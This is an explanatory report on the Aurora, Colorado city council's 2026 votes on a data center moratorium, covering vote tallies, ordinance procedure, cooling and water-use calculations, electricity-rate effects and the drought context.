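# The data center moratorium votes in Aurora, Colorado, in 2026

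## What happened in Aurora, and how the city regulates data centers

On 26 October 2026, the city council of Aurora, Colorado, a large city on the eastern side of Denver, rejected a moratorium on new data centers while residents shouted "shame". On 23 November, it adopted a moratorium that runs through September 2027. A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving a kind of development, usually while officials write rules for it.

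Harford (2026), in *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*, reported the October vote for the local newspaper, Sentinel Colorado, and followed it with *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027* (2026). The two votes belong to a longer series:

- **10 August:** the council rejects a moratorium by six votes to five and orders new rules for data centers instead.
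- **Late August:** it starts drafting the rules and sets a September vote on banning evaporative cooling, which removes heat by letting water evaporate.
- **26 October:** it rejects a moratorium again.
- **9 November:** another push for a moratorium fails, while a ban on tax incentives for data centers advances.
- **23 November:** it adopts a moratorium through September 2027.

The August tally comes from The Center Square's *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers*, the late-August step comes from Denver7's *Aurora city council takes first steps toward data center regulations*, and the results of 9 November come from Harford's *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push* (2026). The later votes arose from Trident, a two-building project that Vantage Data Centers proposed for the Windler development in northeast Aurora.

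### What a data center is, and what a moratorium stops

Colorado has about 57 of the roughly 4,000 data centers in the United States, according to *Data Center Impacts on the Environment, Public Health, and Energy Costs*, a memorandum by the state legislature's nonpartisan staff (Vilonen, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026). Data centers differ mostly in who owns them and who uses them. Some companies keep one on their own premises for their own data. Colocation centers rent space to customers who lack the room or staff to run servers themselves, and cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell remote access to servers in their own buildings. The industry calls the largest sites hyperscale. Hyperscale and colocation centers together held 74 percent of the country's servers in 2024.

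Artificial intelligence has raised demand because developers train and run their systems in data centers. Much of this work runs on graphics processing units, chips that split a calculation among many small cores working in parallel. Vilonen and colleagues trace a sharp rise in the industry's electricity use to 2017, when servers with these chips came into use for AI. They cite estimates by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that data centers used 1.9 percent of American electricity in 2018 and 4.4 percent in 2023, and are projected to use 6.7 to 12 percent in 2028.

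Computing gives off heat, and how a data center removes that heat largely determines how much water it needs. Evaporative cooling consumes water, while closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid and needs little new water. However, Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora considers targeted regulations for new data centers amidst growing concerns* reports that Michael Grassmick, a vice president of the operator QTS Data Centers, told residents at a town hall meeting in Aurora that the less water a data center needs, the more energy it uses.

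Many data centers have little to do with AI. Aurora's oldest dates from the 1990s, and the city's centers also support social media, cloud storage and financial transactions. Some residents still find it hard to separate data centers from AI. Axios' *Aurora mulls data center limits* (2026) quotes Paige Dayton, a 20-year-old who came to a public session worried about jobs for people that age: "If these [data centers] weren't being built, then AI couldn't expand." A city's zoning powers cover a data center's building and site, regardless of what its servers compute.

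A moratorium does not affect existing data centers, as the city of Mattoon, Illinois, told its residents in *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Whether it applies to projects already under review depends on the wording of the measure and on state law.

According to Focal News' *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026), which relies on city documents, Microsoft applied in October to build a data center of about 385,000 square feet near 56th Avenue and the E-470 highway. The company revised its application on 20 November, and the city's review period began on 23 November, hours before the council voted on the moratorium. *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations* (Harford, 2026) reported on 1 December that the project was going ahead despite the moratorium. Vantage abandoned its site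 because of concerns about the nearby neighborhoods, a decision it made before the moratorium passed if Focal News has the order of events right.

### How the council votes

Aurora is a home-rule city, which means it governs itself under a charter its voters adopted. The City of Aurora lists eleven elected officials: a mayor and four council members elected citywide, and six council members elected by ward. Elections are nonpartisan and take place in November of odd-numbered years, so the next regular one is in November 2027, just over a month after the moratorium is due to expire.

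In 2026 the ten council members were Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Alison Coombs, Curtis Gardner, Stephanie Hancock, Gianina Horton, Alli Jackson, Angela Lawson, Ruben Medina and Amy Wiles. Mike Coffman was mayor. Wiles, who represents a fast-growing district in eastern Aurora, and Gardner wrote the two competing August proposals.

Westword once quoted Coffman as saying that the mayor votes "only to make or break a tie" and has no veto over ordinances. If the ten council members split five to five, the mayor's vote decides. Making a tie presumably matters when a member is absent. If the vote stands at five to four, the mayor can join the four, and the tied measure fails.

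If a measure fails on a tie while the mayor is absent, it returns at the next regular meeting so that the mayor can vote on it. The council member who presides in the mayor's place still has only one vote. Kara Mason described these rules in Sentinel Colorado when an earlier mayor, Steve Hogan, was ill.

The reported count for Gardner's resolution in August conflicts with Coffman's description of when the mayor can vote. Sentinel Colorado reported that the resolution passed seven to four and named four council members as opponents. The council has ten members, so a total of eleven votes must include the mayor's. Without Coffman, the count would have been six to four, with no tie to make or break. Either the reported tally is wrong or the mayor can vote in more situations than Coffman described. The six-to-five vote against Wiles's proposal fits his description, because the members split evenly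 and Coffman broke the tie.

The form of a measure matters as well as the count. The council acts by ordinance, resolution or motion, and the City of Aurora states that all legislation must take the form of an ordinance. An ordinance deals with one subject and needs six votes, which is a majority of ten members and also of eleven if the mayor counts. It passes through these steps:

1. A member introduces it at a council meeting.
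2. The city publishes the full text in the local newspaper.
3. The council considers it a second time, no earlier than the seventh day after publication.
4. The city publishes it again, this time by reference only.
5. It takes effect 30 days after that second publication.

An ordinary ordinance therefore takes effect at least 37 days after its first publication. If the city passed a moratorium this way, with no special provision for the interval, developers would have more than five weeks to file applications.

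A resolution is quicker but does less. Gardner's August resolution listed two rules the council wanted: a ban on evaporative cooling, and a requirement in certain areas for landscape buffers and setbacks (minimum distances between a building and a property line or nearby homes). It gave the city manager 35 days to recommend changes, and the binding rules still had to follow. Wiles's rival measure, which Denver7 described as an emergency resolution, would have halted construction while the city adopted its standards.

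### The rules before August 2026

Aurora already regulated data centers before these votes, mostly through rules that also applied to other businesses. Its zoning code allowed them in industrial zones, airport districts and mixed-use zones for offices and industry. In certain other mixed-use zones, a data center was a conditional use, which meant that the developer needed a public hearing and specific approval, and the council made the final decision. Residential zones excluded data centers, but one could still be built on an industrial parcel next to houses. Sentinel Colorado reported that Wiles considered proposing a moratorium before the summer but later preferred narrower rules, including a buffer between data centers and neighborhoods.

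Aurora regulated data centers' water use through its large water user guide, which covers every large development. Projects expected to use more water than certain thresholds can proceed only with measures to make that use sustainable. AI Now Institute's *Establish Application Process for Large-Quantity Water Users*, a policy recommendation to cities, cites this rule as a strong example. According to Rocky Mountain Voice, if a facility uses water that it cannot return to the system, the developer must address that loss before the city approves the project. Evaporated water does not return, and Marshall Brown, the head of the city's utility, Aurora Water, told residents that the standards effectively prohibited data centers that rely heavily on evaporative cooling. The explicit ban on the council's agenda in September would therefore have changed less than its name implies.

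Aurora Water's figures for the existing centers are small:

| Use | Water |
|---|---|
| Average Aurora data center | about 500,000 gallons a month |
| Average golf course | 1 million gallons a day |
| One resident, indoors | about 1,500 gallons a month |
| All Aurora data centers together | 0.3 percent of the city's annual demand |
| Outdoor irrigation across the city | roughly 40 percent of annual demand |

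On these averages, the nine data centers together use as much water in a month as one golf course uses in four and a half days. Most of the data centers' water goes to outdoor irrigation, some of it to meet the city's landscaping requirements. Wiles suggested exempting data centers from those requirements.

The Center Square reported that evaporative systems can use between 300,000 and 5 million gallons a day, and applied an estimate of 1 to 5 million to the large campus under construction in Aurora. Even the lowest of these figures is about 18 times the daily use of an average Aurora data center. These figures are a poor guide to water use in Aurora because the city's standards already kept out heavy evaporative cooling. The two QTS centers in Aurora use a combined 300,000 gallons in their closed-loop systems, which recirculate the same water indefinitely.

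The low figures cover only existing data centers, and much of the worry was about future ones. According to Rocky Mountain Voice, a Colorado Springs resident testified at a legislative hearing in March that the utility there had received ten inquiries from data center developers, who together sought at least 66,000 acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons). Inquiries often don't lead to projects, and Colorado Springs has its own water system, but the testimony helps show why present use did not reassure everyone.

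The city held data centers to the same noise limits as other businesses, and those limits varied by zone and time of day. City Manager Jason Batchelor said the city would evaluate noise when someone complained. Many data centers also keep diesel generators for power failures. The Colorado Air Quality Control Commission enforces the state rules on air pollution from those generators.

### Electricity and the size of the industry

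Aurora has no authority over how data centers affect the energy supply. Denver7 reported that those matters go through the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates utilities, and Xcel Energy, the company whose grid serves the city. The council can save water by pushing operators away from evaporative cooling, but this tends to raise electricity use, which is outside its control.

Residents feared that data centers would raise their electricity bills. Xcel, which sells the power, denied that they add to household rates. Its representative, Hollie Velasquez Horvath, said data centers pay for their own distribution systems and for any transmission lines they require, but this account leaves out the cost of new power plants. Xcel attributed its recent requests for higher rates to maintenance, renewable energy, protection against extreme weather and demand, which it said was growing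 even without data centers.

At the June 2026 town hall, the city counted nine established data centers and five more in its development process. The largest, QTS's center on Gun Club Road, has a capacity of 160 megawatts. A megawatt is a million watts and measures how fast a site draws electricity. Vilonen and colleagues equate 1,000 megawatts with the supply of about 750,000 homes, so at full capacity the QTS center would draw about as much as 120,000 homes.

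The Center Square described a campus under construction on 80 acres beside Denver International Airport, with a planned capacity of over 177 megawatts. That is about as much power as 133,000 homes use, and it would make the site one of Xcel's biggest customers. Colorado's largest single electricity user, a steel mill in Pueblo, can draw 240 megawatts. The article does not name the campus's operator. It may be the QTS site at a later stage of growth, so adding its capacity to the QTS figure could count the same site twice.

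Some council members who opposed Wiles's proposal in August pointed to the revenue from data centers, which Batchelor put at more than $24 million. Property records show that the QTS site paid $4.55 million in property taxes in 2026. The city had also given up some of its revenue through tax incentives, which are reductions or refunds that a government offers to attract a project. For QTS, it approved a rebate of 40 to 60 percent of sales and use tax, up to about $19 million. Data centers provide few permanent jobs after construction. Vilonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 43 workers for every 100 megawatts, which would mean about 76 people at the campus by the airport.

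## August 2026: the council rejects a first moratorium by one vote

In June 2026, residents were asking council member Amy Wiles for a data center moratorium. She told Sentinel Colorado that she wanted to hear from the public before proposing any policy, and that her ward was the most likely place for new data centers. No particular project had prompted the discussion. That month she toured QTS's 65-acre campus, and she later told the roughly 80 people at the town hall that she had not realized the "cloud" was housed in buildings. "It's a data center, and shame on me for not knowing that," she said, according to Axios.

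After the town hall, Wiles leaned toward narrower rules, but by August she again favored a pause. Sentinel Colorado reported that she had looked at what Aurora, Illinois, and Fairfax, Virginia, had done. She settled on six months as a compromise between residents who wanted a ban and people who opposed any moratorium. She called the issue "fairly time-sensitive" and took it directly to the council.

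### The votes of 10 August

The council argued for two hours. It rejected Wiles's resolution by six votes to five, then approved Curtis Gardner's resolution, which ordered new rules without a pause, by seven to four. Sentinel Colorado named the people who voted against each measure. Both tallies add up to eleven, the ten members and the mayor, so everyone else must have voted in favor:

| | Wiles's resolution | Gardner's resolution |
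|---|---|---|
| Andrews, Bergan, Gardner, Hancock, Lawson | against | for |
| Mayor Coffman | against | for |
| Horton | for | for |
| Coombs, Jackson, Medina, Wiles | for | against |

If the reported tallies are right, Gianina Horton was the only person to support both measures. The other four supporters of a pause opposed Gardner's resolution even though its rules overlapped with Wiles's, presumably because they thought it was too weak.

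The council split five to five on Wiles's resolution, and Mike Coffman broke the tie by voting no. The resolution would have failed on a tie anyway, but a yes vote from him would have passed it.

### What the two resolutions contained

Neither Wiles's pause nor Gardner's rules would have applied to the nine existing data centers or the five in the city's development process. For future projects, press reports describe these terms:

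| | Wiles | Gardner |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | six months or indefinite (reports conflict) | none |
| Cooling | ban on evaporative cooling (one report has closed-loop) | ban on evaporative cooling |
| Location | new limits on where data centers can go | no new limits reported |
| Setbacks and landscape buffers | yes, to protect neighborhoods | yes, in certain areas such as mixed-use developments |
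| Permits | special or conditional use permits | no new permits reported |
| Deadline | none reported | city manager to recommend changes within 35 days |
| Other rules | possible | possible, if the city manager recommends them |

Apart from the pause, the resolutions differed most on location and permits. Wiles objected that the city allowed data centers in some areas "right up against neighborhoods". Limits on location would have addressed this objection directly, and wider use of conditional use permits would have brought more projects before the public and the council. Gardner's setbacks could also have helped, but only if the "certain areas" they covered included industrial land next to houses.

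News reports differ on how long the rejected pause would have lasted. Denver7 reported that the council voted down a six-month moratorium on construction. The Center Square reported the same in nearly the same words, so its account may not be independent. But Sentinel Colorado reported that a separate plan for a six-month moratorium came off the agenda at the start of the meeting, and that the council then rejected a resolution containing an indefinite pause on new applications.

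A Sentinel Colorado article from before the meeting suggests how the two versions arose. Wiles was sponsoring a resolution and an ordinance, and the council was due to vote on both. The six-month moratorium was probably the ordinance, since Aurora legislates by ordinance. If it was dropped from the agenda, the resolution would have remained, with a pause that lasted until the city finished its rules. Public commenters at the meeting were still praising the six-month moratorium, which could explain some confusion. This reading best fits the Sentinel's account of the vote, but only the text of the resolution could confirm it.

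Wiles's resolution almost certainly banned evaporative rather than closed-loop cooling, although Sentinel Colorado wrote after the vote that it "also prohibited closed loop cooling". Gardner's resolution banned evaporative cooling, so "also" makes sense only if Wiles's did the same. Before the vote, the newspaper had described Wiles's ban as one on evaporative cooling, and Wiles said that limiting water use was one of her two main aims. A ban on closed-loop cooling would have worked against that aim by outlawing the system that QTS uses to save water.

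### Coffman's reason and the 35-day deadline

Coffman said he supported the narrower measure because of its 30-day timeline, Sentinel Colorado reported. He presumably meant the 35 days that Gardner's resolution gave City Manager Jason Batchelor. If the city could have rules ready in about a month, it had little need for a pause, especially one with no end date.

However, the deadline covered only Batchelor's recommendations. If he used all 35 days, he would deliver them on 14 September. Even if the city had published an ordinance that same day, the new rules would not have taken effect before 21 October, because an ordinary ordinance takes effect at least 37 days after its first publication. Developers would have had about ten weeks from the August vote to file applications before the new rules applied.

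The council began work quickly. By late August, though, Batchelor expected the final vote in late September or early October, according to Denver7. Coffman himself reopened the question in mid-October by calling for a special meeting on a moratorium, as Harford reported in *Mayor Coffman calls for special meeting to reconsider Aurora data center moratorium* (2026).

Wiles told The Center Square that she wanted rules requiring larger setbacks from neighborhoods and public reporting of each data center's energy and water use. She did not expect either from the council's majority, which she thought would favor large businesses over residents.

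### The arguments for and against a pause

Wiles presented the resolution as pro-community rather than anti-business. She wanted the city to do its research before it accepted more projects. She told The Center Square that a moratorium would give the council time to study other cities' rules, listen to residents and make educated decisions. She also supported a cost-benefit analysis that would compare a proposed data center's economic benefits with the water, energy and infrastructure it would need. She thought Aurora had plenty of industrial and warehouse land, so nobody needed to build data centers beside homes.

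Public commenters sided with her. They asked for stricter zoning, buffers and setbacks, and worried about demand for water and electricity. Arvin Martinez told Denver7 that a new data center would be "taking what little water we have" and would raise bills for people who already struggled to pay them. Another resident, Makenna Green, wanted a more measured approach than a "rush into building", but thought people would learn more about data centers as companies built them.

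The case for a pause was weaker on water than the comments suggest. Existing data centers used little of the city's water, its standards already kept out heavy evaporative cooling, and both resolutions called for banning it explicitly. The city could also tighten its cooling rules later for new projects. The case was stronger on location, because a city can't easily move a data center once it is built next to a neighborhood.

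Gardner said that his resolution would produce "appropriate safeguards, both for residents and businesses". Other opponents of Wiles's measure pointed to the revenue from data centers and said they did not want to drive business away. The industry was making the same argument across Colorado. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said that a moratorium makes companies less willing to invest and leads them to see a community as "closed for business". Wilson (2026) published his statement on the day of the Aurora vote, in *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development*. Diorio also asked local leaders to work out "reasonable regulatory frameworks" with the industry, which is close to what Gardner proposed.

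A pause could well have sent some developers elsewhere, but they had fewer places nearby to go because Denver and Jefferson County had already adopted moratoriums. Axios reported that the real estate firm CBRE had said developers were drawn to Aurora by its available land and power. Both would still have been there six months later. An indefinite pause would have been harder for companies to plan around, which is one reason the conflict between the press reports matters.

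Moratoriums in neighboring communities also supported Wiles's argument. Developers shut out of Denver had more reason to apply in Aurora, and each project proposed before the new rules could be another one they didn't cover.

### What the $24 million figure can show

Batchelor said that data centers had generated more than $24 million in revenue. Sentinel Colorado did not report what period the figure covers or break it down by type of tax, so it is hard to interpret.

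The phrase "have generated" makes the $24 million sound like a running total, but without a starting date, readers can't work out what share of the city's annual budget comes from data centers. If the money built up over the roughly 30 years since Aurora's oldest data center opened, the whole industry brought in an average of about $800,000 a year. If it covers a single year, the nine data centers bring in an average of about $2.7 million each.

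The QTS site paid $4.55 million in property taxes in 2026, according to tax records, but part of that went to public schools, so the city received less. If the $24 million were one year's income for the city, most of it would probably come from other taxes, such as sales and use tax on servers and other equipment.

It is also unclear whether Batchelor subtracted tax rebates. The city's rebate to QTS is capped at about $19 million. Even at the highest rebate rate, 60 percent, QTS would have to pay almost $32 million in that tax to reach the cap, which is more than the $24 million Batchelor gave for all data centers. So if the $24 million is everything they have ever paid, before rebates, QTS has not yet received its full rebate, and the city will return part of the company's future tax payments.

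Data centers can bring a local government substantial revenue. Vilonen and colleagues describe Loudoun County, Virginia, where data center revenue lowered residents' tax rates even though the county offered incentives. Other local governments in Virginia collected far less because they had cut their tax rates on business property to attract the industry. Virginia's legislative auditors found that the state recovered 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on its data center tax exemption, slightly more than the 41 cents from its average incentive but still a loss if revenue is the only measure. Aurora's revenue would also depend on the terms it offered.

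The $24 million, whatever period it covers, came from data centers that would have kept operating and paying taxes under Wiles's pause. The revenue at risk was from projects that developers had not yet filed, and the city would have lost it only if those developers had gone elsewhere instead of waiting.

### Whether data centers raise household electricity bills

Xcel Energy told residents that data centers do not affect household rates and that customers pay only for their own use. But a household's bill depends on the price of electricity as well as how much it uses, and a large new customer can change that price.

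A utility recovers its costs through rates that regulators approve. Many of these costs, such as those of power plants and lines, stay about the same however much electricity customers use. Imagine a utility with fixed costs of $900 million a year that sells 9 billion kilowatt-hours, so that each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed cost. A data center then arrives and uses 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a steady draw of about 114 megawatts. Three outcomes are possible:

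- **The utility has spare capacity.** Customers now share the same $900 million across 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and the fixed cost falls to 9 cents.
- **The utility must build, and everyone pays.** New plants and lines add $200 million a year, and the fixed cost rises to 11 cents.
- **The utility must build, and the data center pays.** The data center covers the extra $200 million, and other customers still pay 10 cents.

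Xcel's assurance fits the third outcome, at least for power lines, which its representative said data centers pay for. The assurance is less convincing for power plants. Vilonen and colleagues report that Xcel has proposed a plan that could add more than 6,000 megawatts of generation in Colorado, which would be the largest acquisition the state's Public Utilities Commission has ever approved. After decades of nearly flat demand, the company expects a large increase from data centers, electric vehicles, electric heating and appliances in homes, and the electrification of oil and gas fields. A utility that needs this much new generation has little spare capacity for large new customers.

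Households could also pay for data centers that never open. Developers sometimes submit the same project to several utilities while looking for the best price, so a utility can overestimate how much power it will need. If it builds for a data center that goes elsewhere, closes early or uses less than planned, its other customers may have to cover the cost. Utilities' contracts with data centers are often confidential and may not recover the full cost of serving them.

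Other states have tried to prevent this. Maryland requires its investor-owned utilities to file separate rates for very large customers so that households do not bear their costs, and Oklahoma and Oregon have similar laws. The Colorado measure that Vilonen and colleagues list, House Bill 25-1177, instead expands the use of discounted rates meant to attract businesses. It lets larger customers receive these rates without approval and extends the maximum discount period to 25 years. If a data center's discounted rate did not cover the cost of new power plants, other customers might have to pay the difference.

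The clearest evidence of higher prices comes from outside Colorado. PJM runs the grid in parts of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, and its independent monitor concluded that data center growth was the main reason for tight supply and high prices in PJM's capacity market, which pays power plants to be available. Colorado's system is different because the Public Utilities Commission approves Xcel's rates and reviews its plans for new infrastructure. PJM's experience shows that data centers can raise prices, but not how much they would add to a bill in Aurora.

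The Colorado evidence is about future costs and who might pay them, not what data centers have added to bills so far. Xcel's flat "no" is too strong given this evidence, but the evidence does not prove that Martinez's bill would rise.

A moratorium in Aurora could have done little about this, because Xcel serves customers well beyond the city and a data center in a neighboring community can add to the same shared costs. Sentinel Colorado reported that QTS expected its Colorado sites to draw up to 200 megawatts within five years. That equals about 3 percent of the generation Xcel may add.

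The state had more power to act, but its legislature had failed to agree on a law that spring. One bill would have required data centers with a peak demand above 30 megawatts to seek renewable energy. A rival bill, which the industry supported, would have offered sales tax exemptions and looser energy requirements. Both failed in the last days of the session after compromise talks collapsed, according to Wilson. The sponsors of the renewable energy bill, Senator Cathy Kipp and Representative Kyle Brown, planned to try again in 2027. Brown respected the cities that had adopted moratoriums but wanted a statewide minimum standard because each moratorium would eventually end.

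## September 2026: the ban on evaporative cooling and the dispute over distance from homes

In late August the council advanced both rules in Curtis Gardner's resolution, the ban on evaporative cooling and the setbacks from homes. Harford (2026) reported in *Aurora lawmakers advance rules on data center water use* that the ban would probably reach the agenda on 14 September. The council passed the ban but remained divided over specific setbacks, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora bans evaporative cooling at future data centers* (2026).

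Council members had already argued in August over whether small and large data centers should follow the same rules. Mayor Mike Coffman told them he didn't see why the city "wouldn't want different standards for different sizes", Denver7 reported. Gianina Horton wanted a closer look at noise, even if it was costly.

The ban was probably easier to pass than the setback. Wiles's and Gardner's supporters had both wanted it in August, and the city's water utility was already turning away projects that used evaporative cooling. A setback reduces the land developers can build on, and the council had to choose a distance.

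### What the ban covers

The ban applies to future data centers. If it followed Gardner's resolution, it exempted the five projects already under review. The exemption probably mattered little, because Aurora had restricted evaporative cooling before these votes.

Cole's *As Drought Deepens, Colorado Still Has No Rules*, in Rocky Mountain Voice, describes a tiered framework that Aurora Water built in 2023 and the city put into its code in 2025. The utility looks at how much water a project would use and how much of it would evaporate, and projects that rely on evaporative cooling fall into the most restricted tiers. Shonnie Cline, the utility's deputy director, wrote that new facilities of this kind "are not permitted in Aurora". QTS qualified to build its campus because it uses a different system.

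An explicit ban can still cover data centers that a system of thresholds would miss. A small data center might evaporate too little water to reach the top tier, and one that evaporated water only on hot afternoons might not "rely" on evaporation in Cline's sense. Whether the ban covers such data centers depends on how it defines evaporative cooling.

Even if the 14 September vote was final, the ban could not have taken effect before mid-October, because ordinary ordinances have a 30-day wait.

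### How heat gets from a server to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that a server uses turns into heat. In a large data center with evaporative cooling, the heat typically leaves in these steps:

1. Fans blow air over the hot chips and then across coils filled with cold water, which absorbs the heat.
2. Pumps carry the warmed water to a chiller, a machine that works like a refrigerator and moves the heat into a second stream of water.
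3. The second stream flows to a cooling tower outdoors and trickles down over a large wet surface while fans pull air past it.
4. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it. The rest, now cooler, returns to the chiller.
5. The operator adds fresh water to replace what evaporated.

Some data centers use a simpler version, called direct evaporative cooling. A blower pushes outside air through wet material and then straight into the space that needs cooling, according to WateReuse (2026), an association that promotes water recycling.

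A closed-loop system without evaporation starts the same way but ends differently:

1. Liquid absorbs heat from the air around the servers, or flows through metal plates that sit directly on the chips.
2. Pumps carry it through sealed pipes to equipment outdoors.
3. On a cool day, fans blow outside air across the pipes, and the heat passes through the metal into the air.
4. On a hot day, the outside air can't cool the liquid enough, so a compressor does the extra work.
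5. The same liquid flows back to the servers.

The compressor is the main reason this system needs more electricity. Air alone can't cool a liquid below the air's temperature, but evaporation can, and it works especially well in dry air. Colorado's dry climate therefore suits evaporative cooling, although water is scarce there.

The term "closed loop" can be misleading because the first system also has a sealed loop inside the building and loses water only at the tower. A city that required only closed loops might still get cooling towers. A draft zoning amendment in DeKalb County, Georgia, addresses this by defining a closed-loop system as one that constantly reuses its first load of water and "shall not use evaporative cooling" (DeKalb County, 2025).

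Jeffrey McFarland, an Aurora resident who opposes data centers altogether, told Denver7 that a closed system still contains water and could leak. A leak is possible, but the loss would be limited. QTS's two Aurora centers together hold 300,000 gallons in their closed loops, about as much as a 100-megawatt evaporative site could use in eight hours.

### How much water evaporation uses

That comparison rests on a short calculation. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.45 megajoules of heat, and one megawatt-hour is 3,600 megajoules. For a site that sheds 100 megawatts of heat all year by evaporation alone:

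- 3,600 ÷ 2.45 ≈ 1,470 kilograms, or about 1.5 cubic meters of water per megawatt-hour
- 100 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 876,000 megawatt-hours a year
- 876,000 × 1.47 ≈ 1.3 million cubic meters, or roughly 340 million gallons a year

Real sites can use less water because outside air can do much of the cooling in cold weather, and few data centers run at full capacity every hour. Some of the heat in a cooling tower also warms the air directly instead of evaporating water.

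Data centers with evaporative cooling can also use more water, because minerals stay behind when water evaporates. Operators drain off some of the salty water, called blowdown, before it clogs or corrodes the equipment. If they let the minerals build up to four times their original concentration, a quarter of the incoming water leaves as blowdown and three quarters evaporates. The site would then need about 450 million gallons a year. Aurora Water counts the two separately because blowdown usually goes to a sewer, where a city can treat and reuse it, while evaporated water can't be recovered.

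The City of Aurora puts water consumption at 115 gallons per person per day, and Denver7 reports that drought restrictions cover more than 400,000 residents. Together these figures give a citywide total of about 17 billion gallons a year. The hypothetical site would use about 2 percent of that, over six times as much as all nine existing data centers combined.

Measurements from Oregon show how much the cooling system matters. Portland State University (2026) compares 2024 figures for Google's site in The Dalles, which uses evaporative cooling, with those for Meta's site in Prineville, which uses both outside air and evaporation.

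| | Water per year |
|---|---|
| Aurora's nine data centers | about 54 million gallons |
| Meta, Prineville | 70 million gallons |
| 100 megawatts by evaporation alone (calculated) | 340 million gallons |
| Google, The Dalles | 361 million gallons |
| City of Aurora | about 17 billion gallons |

Meta's site used 1,728 gigawatt-hours of electricity that year, an average of 197 megawatts. Removing that much heat by evaporation alone would have taken about 670 million gallons of water, and the site used roughly a tenth of that amount. The 340 million gallons is therefore a reasonable guide to water use at a site that evaporates water all year, but not at data centers in general.

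National averages also need care, because published figures differ by a factor of five. The Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust* (2026) estimates water use at Colorado's data centers by assuming 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, which it calls an average. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, cites an average of 0.36 liters for 2023. The lower number agrees better with national totals. Vilonen and colleagues cite an estimate that all American data centers consumed 66 billion liters on site that year, or just under 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour. (The memorandum converts this total to over 500,000 acre-feet, but the correct figure is about 53,500, close to what Aurora uses in a year.) The higher number fits sites that depend on evaporation, such as the CoreSite campus in Denver, whose reported maximum of 805,000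 gallons a day equals 2.12 liters per kilowatt-hour.

The Center Square carried a claim that a data center like the 177-megawatt campus under construction in Aurora could use 1 to 5 million gallons of water a day. By the same calculation, evaporation alone could use about 1.6 million gallons a day at that capacity, and blowdown might bring the total to a little over 2 million. Using 5 million gallons a day would require a site two or three times as large.

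### What saving water costs in electricity

Engineers measure the energy side of the trade-off with power usage effectiveness, or PUE. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* defines it as a facility's total annual energy use divided by the energy that its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, lighting and other overheads use 20 percent as much energy as the computing equipment.

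If a data center's computers draw 100 megawatts and switching from evaporative to dry cooling raises its PUE from 1.2 to 1.35, the site needs another 15 megawatts, about as much as 11,000 homes use. The actual increase varies with the climate and the equipment. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) cites one technology company's new campuses in Louisiana, where evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent compared with dry cooling. That range seems to describe peak periods rather than the whole year.

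The University of Arizona Water Resources Research Center (2026) warns that dry cooling may not reduce total water use if the electricity comes from plants that consume a lot of water. According to the national figures in Vilonen and colleagues' memorandum, generating electricity for data centers consumed nearly 800 billion liters of water in 2023, or about 4.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. As a rough estimate, generating the extra 15 megawatts at that rate would consume about 156 million gallons a year, compared with roughly 340 million saved at the site. Dry cooling would still save water overall, but only about half as much as it saves at the site. The net saving would fall to zero if dry cooling needed an extra 33 megawatts.

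Generating Aurora's electricity probably uses less water than the national rate suggests. That rate includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, and Xcel gets about 47 percent of its energy from renewable sources, including wind and solar plants, which use no water once installed. The power plants may also draw on rivers and reservoirs that don't supply the city. Aurora Water has reason to care most about water that leaves its own system.

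Some designs avoid much of the trade-off between electricity and water. According to Vilonen and colleagues, systems that cool equipment with liquid and spray water to cool the outdoor air only when the weather requires it perform well on both. A strict ban on evaporative cooling could rule these out, since the spray works by evaporation. If Aurora's ban covers them, it saves a fairly small amount of water and pushes operators toward systems that use more electricity. A limit on gallons evaporated per megawatt-hour would have allowed efficient hybrids but not ordinary cooling towers, although it would have required metering.

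### The drought and Aurora's water supply

The council wrote the ban during a severe drought. On 6 April it had declared a Stage 1 drought and aimed to cut water use by 20 percent (City of Aurora, 2026). Residents could run sprinklers only two days a week, households that used much more than their winter average paid a surcharge, and restaurants served water only to customers who asked for it.

Aurora stores its water in 12 reservoirs across three river basins and takes about a quarter of its supply from the Colorado River basin. Its Prairie Waters system also draws treated wastewater from the South Platte River through wells and purifies it for drinking. Only water that returns to the river can be reused this way, which is another reason evaporation matters more to the city than ordinary use.

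Aurora's reservoirs were 55 percent full in early summer, compared with about 74 percent normally, according to CBS News' *Aurora reservoir water levels only 55% full*. By 25 October, they had fallen to 39 percent, or 61,644 acre-feet, according to Aurora Water's *Drought* (2026). If the city used about 17 billion gallons a year and no more water arrived, that would last roughly 14 months. The utility aims to keep more than 30 months' supply in reserve.

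Residents cut outdoor water use by 32.75 percent over the summer, more than the city had asked, according to The Denver Focal's *Aurora Residents Cut Water Use by Nearly a Third* (2026). Officials still warned that stricter limits could follow without a good winter snowpack. Outdoor irrigation is about 40 percent of annual demand, so residents probably saved around 2 billion gallons, about forty times what the nine data centers use in a year.

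Existing data centers used so little water that closing them all would barely have helped. But a single 100-megawatt site with evaporative cooling could have used about a sixth of the water residents saved, and people who had let their lawns go brown would have had good reason to object. Timothy Elkins asked Denver7 why Aurora was planning a new data center "when we are in such a drought". Under the ban, a new center would need little water for cooling, though it would still need some for bathrooms and landscaping.

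The city was also scrutinizing businesses other than data centers. In July it was considering penalties for its largest water user, a Niagara bottling plant, which had not yet reduced its consumption despite the restrictions (Harford, 2026, *Aurora considers penalties for Niagara Bottling over drought water use*).

### What distance can do about noise, exhaust and views

A ban on evaporative cooling does not help people who live beside a data center, and it may make their situation slightly worse, because dry cooling tends to need more outdoor fans and compressors. The council addressed that problem with setbacks from homes.

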